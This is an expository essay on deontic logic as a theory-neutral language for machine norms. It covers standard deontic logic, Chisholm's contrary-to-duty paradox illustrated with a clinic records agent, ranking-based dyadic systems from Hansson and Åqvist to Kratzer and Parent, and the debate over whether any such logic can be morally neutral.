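# Deontic logic as a language for AI norms without a chosen moral theory

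## Obligation, permission and the wish for a common language of norms

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition, and of what follows from sentences containing words like "ought", "may" and "must not". For example, if a nurse must lock the drug cabinet, the nurse may not leave it open. Medieval writers noticed that obligation behaves rather like necessity and permission like possibility, but symbolic systems came only in the twentieth century. Ernst Mally published the first in 1926, but it had a fatal defect. One could prove in it that whatever ought to be the case is the case, as Paul McNamara recounts in a handbook essay, *Deontic Logic*. The modern field dates from work that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951.

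A norm is a rule that requires, permits or forbids something, possibly under a condition. To write norms down, deontic logicians use three operators, each of which attaches to a sentence and makes a new one. Op means "it ought to be that p" (or "it is obligatory that p"), Pp means "it is permitted that p", and Fp means "it is forbidden that p". One operator is enough, since O yields the other two (¬ means "not"):

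- Pp = ¬O¬p
- Fp = O¬p

Suppose a software agent handles a clinic's patient records, and let d stand for "the agent discloses a record". Then Fd and O¬d express the same prohibition. Pd means only that there is no obligation not to disclose, so disclosure can be permitted in this sense without anyone having granted permission.

Obligation resembles necessity only in part. Whatever is necessarily true is true, but the agent can disclose a record that it ought not to disclose. Any usable logic of norms has to allow for such violations.

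### Ideal worlds and standard deontic logic

The best-known system is standard deontic logic, or SDL, also called KD after its two axioms. Its semantics uses possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could be, with every sentence settled as true or false. Relative to any given world, the ideal worlds are those in which everything obligatory in the given world holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the truth conditions: Op is true when p holds in every ideal world, Pp when p holds in at least one, and Fp when p holds in none. Every world must have at least one world that is ideal relative to it.

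The axioms are these:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p

K is valid because if p → q and p both hold in every ideal world, then so does q. D rules out conflicting obligations because the semantics requires at least one ideal world, and p and ¬p cannot both hold in it. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, state D as the claim that there is always a world in which all the norms hold together.

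SDL also contains ordinary propositional logic, including modus ponens (from p and p → q, infer q), and a rule of necessitation, by which Op holds whenever logic alone proves p. By that rule, it ought to be that the agent either discloses or doesn't, which is trivial but harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule as a convenience that few people have defended on its merits. The rule matters more when combined with K, because Oq then follows from Op whenever q follows logically from p.

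The arrow in these formulas is the material conditional. The formula p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. This convention is harmless in most of mathematics, but it causes considerable problems below.

The user supplies the set of ideal worlds, and the logic then determines which "ought" sentences are true. These truth conditions don't specify what makes a world ideal, which will appeal to anyone who wants to give norms to a machine without first settling moral philosophy.

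### Why a designer might want one language

The main ethical theories differ in structure as well as in their verdicts. According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Deontological theories include duties or prohibitions that apply even when breaking them would do more good. (Despite the similar name, deontic logic is not specific to deontological ethics.) In Kant's deontological theory, an act is permissible only if the agent could consistently will that everyone act on its maxim, the principle behind the act. Pluralists recognise several basic duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, but no single formula for settling every conflict between them.

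Suppose a medical researcher asks the clinic's agent for a patient's record that could help other patients, but the patient has refused to share it. A utilitarian would weigh the expected benefit against the harm, including the damage to trust in the clinic. A Kantian would ask whether anyone could will a general practice of breaking confidences when it is useful. A pluralist would see a duty of confidentiality and a duty to help, and would have to judge which matters more here. A designer who builds any one of these procedures into the agent takes a side that many of the clinic's patients and staff reject.

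The second, less philosophical reason is that the agent's norms come from several sources: data-protection law, the clinic's own rules, its contracts, and ordinary morality. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) lists, among the tasks of a normative reasoner, checking whether a norm in one regulation is consistent with norms from another. That check requires both norms to be in the same notation. If the legal rules were written in one formalism and the moral ones as a utility function, a conflict between them might go unnoticed until the agent had to act.

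The wish is for a language in which lawyers, managers and moral philosophers of different schools can all write their norms, with logical rules that none of them has reason to reject. People disagree about whether standard deontic logic (SDL) or any of its successors can be neutral in this way, and about what "neutral" should mean.

### Proving that a robot keeps to a code

In machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act ethically, this idea had been proposed by 2005. That autumn there was a symposium on the subject, whose contents were published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2005). Several of the proposals were tied to a particular moral theory. One was for a mobile robot based on utilitarianism. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) considered a Kantian machine that sorts actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by testing whether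 their maxims are consistent. *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, by Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, instead proposed using formal proofs to establish that an agent's actions are permissible.

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that robots perform only those actions that can be proved permissible "in a human-selected deontic logic". They declared no preference among ethical theories and aimed to serve whatever preference the overseers had. An overseer could even mix theories, with a utilitarian code for the dosage of painkillers and a deontological one for mercy killing. Bringsjord's (2006) slides, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, broke the method into four steps. People choose the theory, principles and rules, formalise them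 in a deontic logic, and mechanise that logic so that a computer can search for proofs in it. From then on, the robot needs a proof of permissibility, expressible in plain English, for every action it takes.

Their main argument for this was that a proof gives more reason to trust a robot than testing does. A robot can behave well in a thousand trials and misbehave in the next, but a proof covers every case its premises describe.

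The worked example is a hospital ward with two robots. One looks after a patient on life support and could switch the machine off so that five people on waiting lists receive organs. The other looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive drug to save money. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote four candidate codes. A harsh utilitarian code obliges the first robot to end life support, and an extended version also obliges the second to withhold the drug. A code closer to common sense forbids the second robot to delay the drug, and its extended version also forbids the first to end life support. They rated the four possible outcomes from very good to very bad, using plus and minus signs instead of numbers to avoid suggesting a utilitarian measure. They then checked whether the best outcome could be proved to follow from each code, assuming that the robots meet their obligations.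 It followed only from the code that forbids both actions. Furbach and colleagues later rewrote the example in plain SDL and got the same answer from the theorem prover Hyper in about 2.6 seconds.

The proof doesn't cover the moral reasoning that leads from "maximise well-being" to "end life support". Each code simply lists a verdict for the actions it covers, so people must do that reasoning beforehand. The designers also supplied the marks on the outcomes. That is arguably as it should be, if people are to choose the ethics and the machine is only to follow it. The choice of logic is more awkward. SDL can't represent agents or their actions, so Bringsjord and colleagues turned to a system by the philosopher John Horty, which they describe as a "utilitarian formulation of multi-agent deontic logic". The success of the SDL version suggests that this toy case didn't need Horty's system. It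 is still odd that a method meant to serve every moral theory used a logic described as utilitarian.

Bringsjord and colleagues also acknowledged a gap in their method. They required robots to take only permissible actions and to perform all their obligatory ones, but these rules do not cover what to do after somebody has done wrong. The gap matters even if the robots never fail, because the people working with them will. For this problem, Bringsjord and colleagues pointed to a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963.

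### The clinic agent after a disclosure

Let n stand for "the agent notifies the patient that it has disclosed the record". The clinic's policy and the facts come to four sentences:

1. The agent ought not to disclose the record.
2. If it discloses the record, it ought to notify the patient.
3. If it does not disclose the record, it ought not to notify the patient.
4. It has disclosed the record.

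These sentences are ordinary. The third is included because a false notice would alarm a patient for no reason. The second is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once another obligation has been broken. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. A translation into SDL should preserve both features.

The first sentence becomes O¬d and the fourth becomes d. The two conditionals are harder, because the O can stand either inside the conditional, in front of its second half, or outside, in front of the whole. Chisholm's original concerned a man called Jones, who ought to go to the help of his neighbours and to tell them he is coming if he goes, and its wording suggests one reading of each kind. Applied to the clinic, that gives d → On for the second sentence and O(¬d → ¬n) for the third. A contradiction follows in four steps:

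- K turns O(¬d → ¬n) into O¬d → O¬n.
- That and O¬d give O¬n: the agent ought not to notify.
- d → On and d give On: the agent ought to notify.
- By D, On implies ¬O¬n, which contradicts the second step.

Putting both conditionals inside O, which is natural because their grammar is alike, makes the duty to notify redundant. The second sentence becomes O(d → n). Since a material conditional with a false first half is true, ¬d implies d → n, and so O(d → n) already follows from the ban on disclosure, O¬d. Worse, O¬d implies O(d → q) for any q, including "the agent sells the record to an advertiser". O(d → n) and d together also do not yield On, so an agent that has disclosed a record could not derive its duty to notify from the rule meant for that case.

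If the O goes inside both conditionals instead, the third sentence becomes ¬d → O¬n. Then d alone makes it true, again because the first half is false, and d would also make ¬d → On true. The one remaining combination has both defects.

| "If it discloses, it ought to notify" | "If it does not disclose, it ought not to notify" | Result in SDL |
|---|---|---|
| d → On | O(¬d → ¬n) | Contradiction |
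| O(d → n) | O(¬d → ¬n) | The duty to notify follows from O¬d |
| d → On | ¬d → O¬n | The duty not to notify follows from d |
| O(d → n) | ¬d → O¬n | Both conditionals are redundant |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives several reasons why giving up axiom D doesn't save the first translation, though some people would drop D anyway because they think real moral dilemmas exist. The agent would still be obliged to notify and obliged not to, although the policy contains no such dilemma. And without D, On and O¬n together imply Or for every sentence r. An ideal world would have to contain both n and ¬n, which is impossible, so there are no ideal worlds and every sentence is trivially true in all of them. Every reading that yields On also has another odd consequence. Since O¬d also holds, it follows that O(¬d ∧ n), which means it ought to be that the agent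 keeps the record private and notifies the patient of having disclosed it.

Some logicians solve the puzzle by attaching times to obligations, but this doesn't work for every version of the example. It has some appeal for the sentences as they stand, since the first obligation could be in force before the disclosure and the duty to notify after it. But suppose the policy is that the agent ought not to disclose at noon, but that if it is going to, it ought to notify the patient at eleven. Both norms are then in force at eleven. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who proposed one of the more elaborate solutions, require any adequate solution to cover examples in which time plays no part.

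Benzmüller and colleagues found the same trouble in actual law, using an example built around the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Personal data must be processed lawfully, and whoever has processed data unlawfully must erase it. An agreement with a customer may add a duty to keep the data if the processing is lawful. In the example, some data is processed unlawfully. When the researchers encoded this in SDL, a proof assistant derived a contradiction within milliseconds. It also proved an obligation to kill Mary, a person in the example with no connection to the breach.

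Almost everyone in the field now accepts that SDL cannot express a conditional like the second sentence of the clinic's policy, and new systems still have to handle Chisholm's puzzle. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which encodes norms as constraints in a logic program, treats it as the chief paradox to resolve. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) presents the same puzzle using the example of a manager who ought to review a budget.

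SDL divides worlds only into ideal ones and the rest. Since the agent ought not to disclose, no ideal world contains a disclosure, and SDL treats all the worlds that do contain one alike, whether or not the patient learns of it. To express the duty to notify, a logic has to distinguish better from worse among the non-ideal worlds, usually by ranking them.

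## How a ranking of possible worlds makes an "ought" sentence true

According to the logician Xavier Parent, models that rank possible worlds by how good they are seem to have first appeared in print in a 1969 paper by Bengt Hansson. They come with a new operator, O(q/p), which means "given p, it ought to be that q". The operator contains no material arrow, so there is no need to decide whether the O belongs inside or outside the conditional.

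A model has three parts:

- a set of possible worlds
- a betterness relation, which holds between two worlds when one is at least as good as the other
- a valuation, which fixes which basic sentences are true in which worlds

O(q/p) is true exactly when q is true in all the best of the worlds where p is true. This can be called the best-worlds rule, and Hansson, Risto Hilpinen and Lennart Åqvist all use versions of it. Conditional permission, P(q/p), is true exactly when q is true in at least one of the best p-worlds. The unconditional Oq is the special case in which the condition is a tautology and so excludes no worlds. The best worlds overall then take the place of SDL's ideal worlds.

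David Lewis illustrated the idea with a robbery in a 1974 paper, reprinted in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (Lewis, 2000). Nobody ought to rob you, but given that somebody has, you ought to be helped. The robbery rules out the best worlds, and among the worlds that contain it, the best are some of those where you are helped.

### Four worlds in the clinic

The clinic's policy mentions only disclosure (d) and notice (n), so four kinds of world are enough to model it. From best to worst, one natural ranking is:

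| Rank | World | Does the agent disclose? | Does it notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | no | no |
| 2 | False alarm | no | yes |
| 3 | Reported breach | yes | yes |
| 4 | Secret breach | yes | no |

All three norms come out true:

- O¬d: the best world overall is the clean one, which contains no disclosure.
- O(n/d): of the two worlds with a disclosure, the reported breach is better, and it contains a notice.
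- O(¬n/¬d): of the two worlds without a disclosure, the clean one is better, and it contains no notice.

The fourth sentence, that the agent has disclosed the record, is true in both breach worlds, so it is consistent with the policy. The four sentences are also independent, and no SDL translation makes them both consistent and independent. Swapping the two breach worlds in the ranking makes only O(n/d) false. Swapping the clean world and the false alarm makes only O(¬n/¬d) false. Moving the reported breach to the top makes only O¬d false. The ban on disclosure also doesn't imply that an agent that discloses ought to sell the record to an advertiser. That would require the agent to sell the record in the best worlds with a disclosure, and the ban doesn't imply that it does.

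In a survey chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems Volume 2* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2021), Parent gives the same ranking for Chisholm's original puzzle, using different letters.

The norms don't fix the whole ranking. There are 24 ways to rank four worlds without ties, and three of them make the whole policy true. In all three, the clean world comes first and the reported breach ranks above the secret one. They differ only in where they place the false alarm, which the policy doesn't settle. If the false alarm comes second, O(¬d/n) is true, which means that, given that the agent sends a notice, it ought not to have disclosed anything. If the false alarm ranks below the reported breach, O(d/n) is true instead, which means that, given a notice, there ought to have been a disclosure. Nobody at the clinic wrote either norm, so whoever completes the ranking adds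 one of them, probably without noticing.

### From the fact of disclosure to the duty to notify

Suppose the agent has now disclosed the record. O(n/d) and d are both true, but it does not follow that the agent ought to notify the patient (On). Inferring Oq from O(q/p) and p, which logicians call factual detachment, fails here because On depends on the best world overall. That is still the clean world, which contains no notice, so O¬n is true.

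O¬n follows by a different rule, deontic detachment, which derives Oq from Op and O(q/p). The agent ought not to disclose, and given no disclosure it ought not to notify, so it ought not to notify. This inference is valid under the best-worlds rule. If factual detachment were valid too, On and O¬n would both follow, and the contradiction from the first SDL translation would return. A ranking therefore avoids Chisholm's puzzle partly because it makes factual detachment invalid, even though the agent seems to need that inference.

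Van Fraassen (1972), in *The Logic of Conditional Obligation*, argued that the refusal is correct. In his example, John Doe has wronged Suzy Mae and therefore ought to marry her, but he has also shot her, so no marriage is possible. The conditional obligation is true and its condition is met, but it would be absurd to conclude that John ought to marry her. The clinic case could be similar if the patient had died before the disclosure.

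Van Fraassen compared the problem to one about probability. If the probability of rain given clouds is 80 per cent, and there are clouds, it doesn't follow that one should be 80 per cent confident of rain, because one may also know that the air is very dry. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's remedy was to apply a conditional probability only when its condition sums up all the available evidence. Van Fraassen proposed the same for obligations. If p sums up everything that one knows will be the case whatever one does, and O(q/p) is true, then one ought to bring about q, or at least try to. The formal language can't express this instruction, which van Fraassen called a practical judgment, but it can express the conditional obligation that justifies it.

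For the clinic's agent, this means that some other part of the software, outside the logic, has to collect the facts that are now beyond the agent's control. This works well after the disclosure, but it doesn't help with the policy that an agent which is going to disclose at noon ought to notify at eleven. At eleven the agent can still refrain from disclosing, so the disclosure isn't yet one of those facts.

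One can also try to bring the step inside the logic. Prakken and Sergot's *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* extended the ranking systems with a notion of necessity to separate obligations that hold in a context from conditional ones. Åqvist's language has such an operator, □p, for "p is settled as true", and □d together with O(n/d) does imply On. But □d is true only if every world in the model contains a disclosure. This removes the clean world, so O¬d is false. Worse, Od is true, since all the best remaining worlds contain a disclosure. An auditor using this model would conclude that the agent broke no norm by disclosing. To tell the agent what to do next and also record what it did wrong, one has to keep both the wide set of worlds and the narrow set in which disclosure is settled.

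### When worlds get better without end

The best-worlds rule assumes that some worlds are best. Suppose that after a disclosure, an earlier notice is always better than a later one. A delay of thirty minutes is better than an hour, fifteen minutes is better than thirty, and so on. If time is continuous, every delay has a shorter one, so no world with a disclosure is best.

The rule then fails, because it makes everything obligatory given a disclosure. Since there are no best d-worlds, it is trivially true that all of them contain a notice, that none of them does, and that the agent sells the record in all of them.

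One response is to forbid such models by adopting the limit assumption, which in its simplest form is that whenever there are any p-worlds, at least one of them is best. Lewis rejected this assumption and preferred a different truth condition, which Sven Danielsson and van Fraassen had also proposed. On this condition, O(q/p) is true when some world with both p and q is better than every world with p and without q. It can be called the comparison rule, because it compares worlds without requiring that any of them be best.

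The comparison rule gives the clinic a sensible duty again. A disclosure with a notice after thirty minutes is better than any disclosure with a notice after an hour or more, or with no notice. So given a disclosure, the agent ought to notify within the hour. The agent has no duty to sell the record, because for any world with a sale there is a better one without it (assuming that sales don't improve anything).

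The comparison rule has a problem too, because the same reasoning works for every length of time, however short. The agent ought to notify within a minute, within a second, and within any shorter time. It can meet any one of these duties but not all of them, since any actual delay is longer than some of the limits. This seems to me a milder problem than making everything obligatory, but it means an agent can be certain to fail through no fault of its own.

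The best-worlds rule and the comparison rule give the same results when the ranking is transitive, compares every pair of worlds and satisfies the limit assumption. Loewer and Belzer note in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that accepting or rejecting the limit assumption does not change which formulas are valid in Lewis's system.

Software usually works with finitely many worlds, and there an endless ascent is impossible. The remaining danger is a cycle. On finite models, as *LEGO-like Small-Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics* (2024) explains, the limit assumption can give way to the simpler demand that betterness never run in a circle. Circles can arise quite innocently. Suppose the clinic ranks three ways of notifying a patient by majority vote:

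- The doctor prefers phone to letter and letter to email.
- The lawyer prefers letter to email and email to phone.
- The patients' representative prefers email to phone and phone to letter.

Majorities then prefer phone to letter, letter to email, and email to phone. No way of notifying is best, so the best-worlds rule again makes everything obligatory.

### Åqvist's systems E, F and G

Hansson described three systems by their models, without axioms. Spohn (1975), in *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic*, gave an axiom system for Hansson's semantics and proved it correct, complete and decidable. Åqvist later rebuilt the three systems in a richer language and called them E, F and G. They differ in how strong their conditions on the betterness relation are. Parent added an intermediate system, F+(CM), named after its extra law, cautious monotony.

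| System | Demand on the betterness relation | Characteristic law |
|---|---|---|
| E | None | None beyond the basic axioms |
| F | If p is possible, there is a best p-world | If p is possible, O(q/p) → P(q/p) |
| F+(CM) | Every p-world is best or has a better one that is best | (O(q/p) ∧ O(r/p)) → O(r/p∧q) |
| G | The limit assumption holds, and the relation is transitive and compares every pair of worlds | (P(q/p) ∧ O(r/p)) → O(r/p∧q) |

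The law for F rules out conflicting obligations under any condition that could be true. Under the laws for F+(CM) and G, an obligation still holds when something is added to its condition, provided the addition is obligatory in the case of F+(CM), or at least permitted in the case of G. For example, suppose that given a disclosure, the agent may notify by letter and ought to notify within a day. In G it follows that given a disclosure and a letter, the agent still ought to notify within a day.

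One of E's basic axioms is SDL's K with the same condition attached to every O. Another, O(p/p), is more controversial and has been debated at length. If d stands for "the agent discloses", the axiom implies that, given that the agent discloses, it ought to be that the agent discloses. The best-worlds rule makes this true automatically, since the best d-worlds are all d-worlds. The axiom is easiest to accept if "given d" means "holding d fixed". A further axiom reflects Åqvist's use of one ranking for all worlds, whereas van Fraassen's models let the ranking vary from world to world.

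Demands on the relation correspond to laws less closely than the table may suggest. Parent's chapter in Gabbay and colleagues collects results showing that some strong-looking demands add no laws by themselves. If the relation is required only to compare every pair of worlds, the valid formulas are still exactly those of E. Adding that requirement to the limit assumption alone gives only F. The requirement makes a difference when combined with transitivity, but only if a "best" world is defined as one that no other world is better than. If a best world instead has to be at least as good as all the others, transitivity and the limit assumption are enough for G.

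The different traditions converge on equivalent systems at the strong end. *Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2024) describes G as equivalent to a system of Lewis's and to van Fraassen's system CD, even though Lewis and van Fraassen started from the comparison rule.

They study E. They write that, before their work, G was the only one of these logics with an analytic proof system, in which one searches for a proof by breaking a formula into its parts. They built one for E with an auxiliary operator that means "in every better world". A world is a best p-world when p is true there and false in every better world, so the operator lets a proof handle bestness step by step. They showed that the system doesn't need the cut rule, which would make the search harder to control by introducing intermediate formulas that need not appear in the conclusion.

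A refined version of the system always finds either a proof that a formula is valid or a countermodel showing that it isn't. Readers can see which norms a proof used, and the size of a countermodel grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. Deciding validity in E is in co-NP, so it is no harder than deciding validity in ordinary propositional logic. An engineer who asked why "notify" doesn't follow outright from the clinic's policy would get a small model like the one with four worlds.

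### Kratzer's facts and ideals

All these systems take the ranking as given. To explain how words like "ought" and "must" work in ordinary speech, the linguist Angelika Kratzer built the ranking from two things that the context of a sentence supplies. The first is a set of relevant facts, which determines the worlds under consideration. The second is a list of ideals, such as the provisions of a law or the rules of a clinic. On Kratzer's account, a world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every ideal on the list that the other satisfies.

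The clinic's three norms can serve as the list: no disclosure, a notice if there is a disclosure, and no notice if there is no disclosure. Material conditionals cause no problems here because they are used only to sort worlds.

| World | Ideals it breaks |
|---|---|
| Clean | None |
| False alarm | No notice without a disclosure |
| Reported breach | No disclosure |
| Secret breach | No disclosure; notice after a disclosure |

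The clean world is better than all the others. The reported breach is better than the secret one, which breaks the same ideal and one more. The false alarm is neither better nor worse than either breach, because it breaks an ideal that they satisfy and satisfies one that they break. So the list fixes exactly as much of the ranking as the policy did, leaving the place of the false alarm open. The two unwritten norms about what ought to be the case given a notice also disappear, since neither the false alarm nor the reported breach is better than the other.

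Gaps of this kind require a more careful truth condition, because a sentence might hold at the top of one branch of the ranking and fail at the top of another. Roughly, Kratzer's condition makes "ought p" true if, for every world under consideration, there is a world at least as good where p is true, and p is also true in every world at least as good as that one. The condition needs neither the limit assumption nor a complete ranking. Parent's chapter in Gabbay and colleagues shows that a rule of this form yields F+(CM) if the relation is transitive and every world is at least as good as itself. It yields G if the relation also compares every pair of worlds.

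For Kratzer, an "if" clause adds its content to the facts. "If the agent discloses the record, it ought to notify the patient" is true because "it ought to notify the patient" is true once we exclude the worlds without a disclosure. This also explains why factual detachment is tempting. After the disclosure, people at the clinic take it for granted, so the context excludes the clean world and "it ought to notify the patient" is true as they use it. When they turn to blame and say that the agent ought not to have disclosed the record, they are considering the clean world again. People make these shifts without effort, but a program needs explicit instructions about which facts to hold fixed for each question.

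### The ranking as a parameter

Like SDL, this machinery looks neutral between moral theories because its truth conditions let the user specify which worlds are good. A utilitarian can rank worlds by total well-being and the clinic's lawyer can rank them by breaches of the law, and the definition of O(q/p) is the same for both. They will disagree about which "ought" sentences are true, but they can agree on which inferences are valid, because a valid inference must hold for every ranking of the permitted kind. In Kratzer's version, changing the moral theory means changing the list of ideals.

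Yet some of the people who developed the method described it in less neutral terms. Van Fraassen explained O(q/p) as meaning something like "given p, to maximise value requires that q", and said that the account had an "axiological slant", a leaning towards theories that start from what is good. To him, some axioms of CD, such as the principle that what ought to be the case given p depends only on the p-worlds, seemed acceptable without this slant. Three others reflect it by defining "better" in terms of conditional obligation and requiring it to behave as a betterness relation should, for instance by being transitive. Ciabattoni and colleagues also trace the framework to the classical theory of rational choice, and say that both assume a normative judgment results from maximising. The user may therefore choose any ranking, but has to express a moral view as a ranking.

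### Exceptions and a second ranking

Rules with exceptions cause a different problem. Suppose the clinic's agent ought not to disclose the record, but ought to disclose it if a court orders it to. Let c stand for "there is a court order". The norms are O¬d and O(d/c), and together they imply O¬c, that there ought not to be a court order. If one of the best worlds overall contained an order, it would also be one of the best worlds with an order, so the agent would disclose in it. But the agent discloses in none of the best worlds overall, so none of them contains an order.

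The same reasoning is right for a breach of duty, which ought not to happen, but a court order is just an unusual circumstance. John Horty has pressed this objection to ranking semantics for decades, using the example of a rule of etiquette against eating with one's fingers that has an exception for asparagus. Horty also pointed out that people apply a general rule to special cases until they learn of an exception. An agent told only not to disclose should conclude that it ought not to disclose on a Tuesday, or to a journalist, or under a court order. When it learns the rule about court orders, it should withdraw the last conclusion and keep the others. In E, F and G, none of these conclusions follows from O¬d alone, and adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

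Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, answers Horty with two rankings of possible worlds, one by ideality and one by normality. Both come from lists the designer writes down, which contain the norms and statements about what is normally the case, here that there is normally no court order.

In the ranking by ideality, one world is at least as good as a second if the second violates every norm that the first violates. This resembles Kratzer's method except in what counts as a violation. If a more specific norm overrides a general one, the general norm doesn't count as violated in the cases that the specific norm covers. Parent's definition of overriding excludes rules for what to do after a breach, so "If it discloses the record, it ought to disclose it only to a doctor" doesn't cancel the ban on disclosure.

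| World | Normal? | Norm it violates |
|---|---|---|
| No order, no disclosure | yes | None |
| No order, disclosure | yes | Do not disclose |
| Order, disclosure | no | None |
| Order, no disclosure | no | Disclose if a court orders it |

The truth condition adapts the comparison rule. Take the most normal worlds with p and q, and the most normal worlds with p and without q. O(q/p) is true if some world in the first group is such that no world in the second is at least as good. The clinic then gets the verdicts it wants:

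- O¬d is true. The most normal worlds on both sides contain no court order, and there the agent does better not to disclose.
- O(d/c) is true, since disclosing under an order violates nothing and refusing violates a norm.
- O¬c is false, because disclosing under an order is as good as keeping the record private without one.

The first verdict depends on the normality ranking. Without it, the world where the agent discloses under an order would count against O¬d, because that world is as good as any other, and the general ban would no longer hold in the model. Parent calls this the drowning effect. An auditor could then no longer check whether the agent had complied with the ban.

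Norms unrelated to the exception still apply. If the agent also ought to log every request, it ought to log requests that come with a court order. Parent proves more generally that a norm carries over to any more specific condition, provided no other norm overrides it and it is possible to comply with it under that condition.

The gain depends on having the right statements about normality. A clinic that does forensic work might receive court orders for half its records. The designer could not then truthfully write that there is normally no order. Without that statement the ban on disclosure drowns again, although the staff would surely still regard it as their general rule. Parent also leaves for later work the case where one norm outweighs another because it is more important rather than more specific.

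The paper also connects rankings of worlds with norm-based logics, which derive obligations from an explicit list of norms. One of these, constrained input/output logic, handles conflicts by finding the largest sets of norms that are jointly consistent with the facts. Parent considers models without normality statements, in which the norms alone determine the ideality ranking and every consistent combination of basic facts occurs in some world. In these models, the best-worlds rule yields exactly the obligations that constrained input/output logic derives, provided that each general norm's condition includes its exceptions. For the comparison rule, Parent proves only that every obligation the norm-based logic derives from a possible condition is also true under the ranking.

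## What it would mean for a deontic logic to be neutral

Van Fraassen's 1972 logic of conditional obligation treats "ought" as a matter of maximising value. In *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973), van Fraassen argued against basing deontic logic on this idea, the axiological thesis. According to that thesis, something ought to be the case if and only if it is better overall on some scale of values. The best-worlds rule amounts to the same thesis, so the argument, if sound, counts against every system from E to G.

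Innala (2000), in *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic*, reconstructs the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. It is a tenable ethical position that some ethical conflicts are unresolvable.
2. The axiological thesis rules out unresolvable conflicts.
3. Theses of metaethics do not rule out tenable ethical positions.
4. So the axiological thesis is not a thesis of metaethics.
5. Deontic logic should not be founded on anything except theses of metaethics.
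6. So deontic logic should not be founded on the axiological thesis.

Metaethics studies what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true, while ethics proper studies which acts are right. Innala finds it unclear where van Fraassen draws that line, but the argument for neutrality does not depend on it. Deontic logic should still not be founded on any thesis that rules out a tenable ethical position.

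### Conflicts without a solution

Suppose a doctor at the clinic learns that a patient has a dangerous infection. The patient insists on secrecy, and the patient's partner is at risk. The doctor ought to keep the confidence and ought to warn the partner. On most moral theories, one of these duties overrides the other. Someone who believes in genuine moral dilemmas may think that both duties still hold, so the doctor does wrong either way.

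Few famous philosophers have held that belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for dilemmas, and philosophers began to challenge the assumption only in the last sixty years or so. But premise 1 requires only that the position be tenable, and the best support for that comes from an opponent, Sayre-McCord (2013). In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, he argues that there are no dilemmas but denies that logic can establish this. Ross thought that "I ought to keep the promise" and "I ought to break it" were inconsistent. Sayre-McCord replies that Op and O¬p contradict each other no more than "I can leave the room" and "I can stay" do. To get a contradiction, one has to add principles, such as that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Believers in dilemmas reject some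 of those principles, so insisting on them doesn't settle whether dilemmas are possible.

Sayre-McCord's own argument is that it is unfair to demand the impossible. If a theory allows dilemmas but also implies that such demands are unfair, one change would make it better by its own standards. The change is to replace any two duties that nobody could fulfil together with a single duty to do one or the other. One objection is that this only describes a better morality, just as a fairer tax code is not the tax code we have. Sayre-McCord accepts this about law but argues that in morality, finding better principles is a reason to doubt that the old ones were right.

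I doubt that this reply will persuade someone who thinks morality is sometimes unfair, and *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* concludes that there is as yet no good reason to rule out theories with dilemmas. Premise 1 doesn't depend on who wins, because the dispute is a moral one and a logic with axiom D assumes one side's conclusion.

Premise 2 is easier to defend. If what ought to be is exactly what is better on the whole, the doctor can't have two incompatible duties, because each act would have to be better than the other. Innala says that when neither is better, the doctor ought to do one or the other and may choose which.

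Isaac Levi, in *Hard Choices* (1986), agreed with van Fraassen that unresolved conflicts are common and that they defeat the axiological thesis. They disagreed about axiom D, the principle that two acts can't both be obligatory if one can't do both. Van Fraassen thought that it also excludes unresolved conflict, and conjectured that whoever devised it "had a certain ethical bias", perhaps a utilitarian one. Levi saw no reason to read it that way. A doctor can be torn between secrecy and safety, with no common scale for the two, and still not be under two obligations. So people who think that values can conflict beyond resolution can reject the axiological thesis and still accept axiom D, unless they think the doctor really has both duties.

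### Whether any logic could meet the demand

Innala grants premise 1 for the sake of argument but disputes the demand for neutrality. A logic of necessity, time or obligation needs a semantics, and whoever builds that semantics has to make philosophical choices.

The main comparison is with quantified modal logic, which combines "necessarily" with "every" and "some". One handbook survey covered eleven competing systems. One choice their builders faced was whether all possible worlds contain the same objects. That choice affects whether the Barcan formula holds, which lets one infer "necessarily, everything is F" from "everything is necessarily F". Suppose each thing that exists is necessarily not a dragon. If every world has the same objects, it follows that necessarily, nothing is a dragon. But if other worlds can contain things that don't exist in ours, some of those things may be dragons,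 and the inference fails. Some philosophers have argued for the formula and others have built systems without it, so anyone building a system has to take a position on a disputed question.

Temporal logic has the same difficulty, since a logic suited to Newton's universe differs considerably from one suited to Einstein's. Even classical propositional logic excludes true contradictions, which some rival logics allow. Innala concludes that anyone who holds deontic logic to van Fraassen's demand must also give up much of philosophical logic, and prefers to drop the demand.

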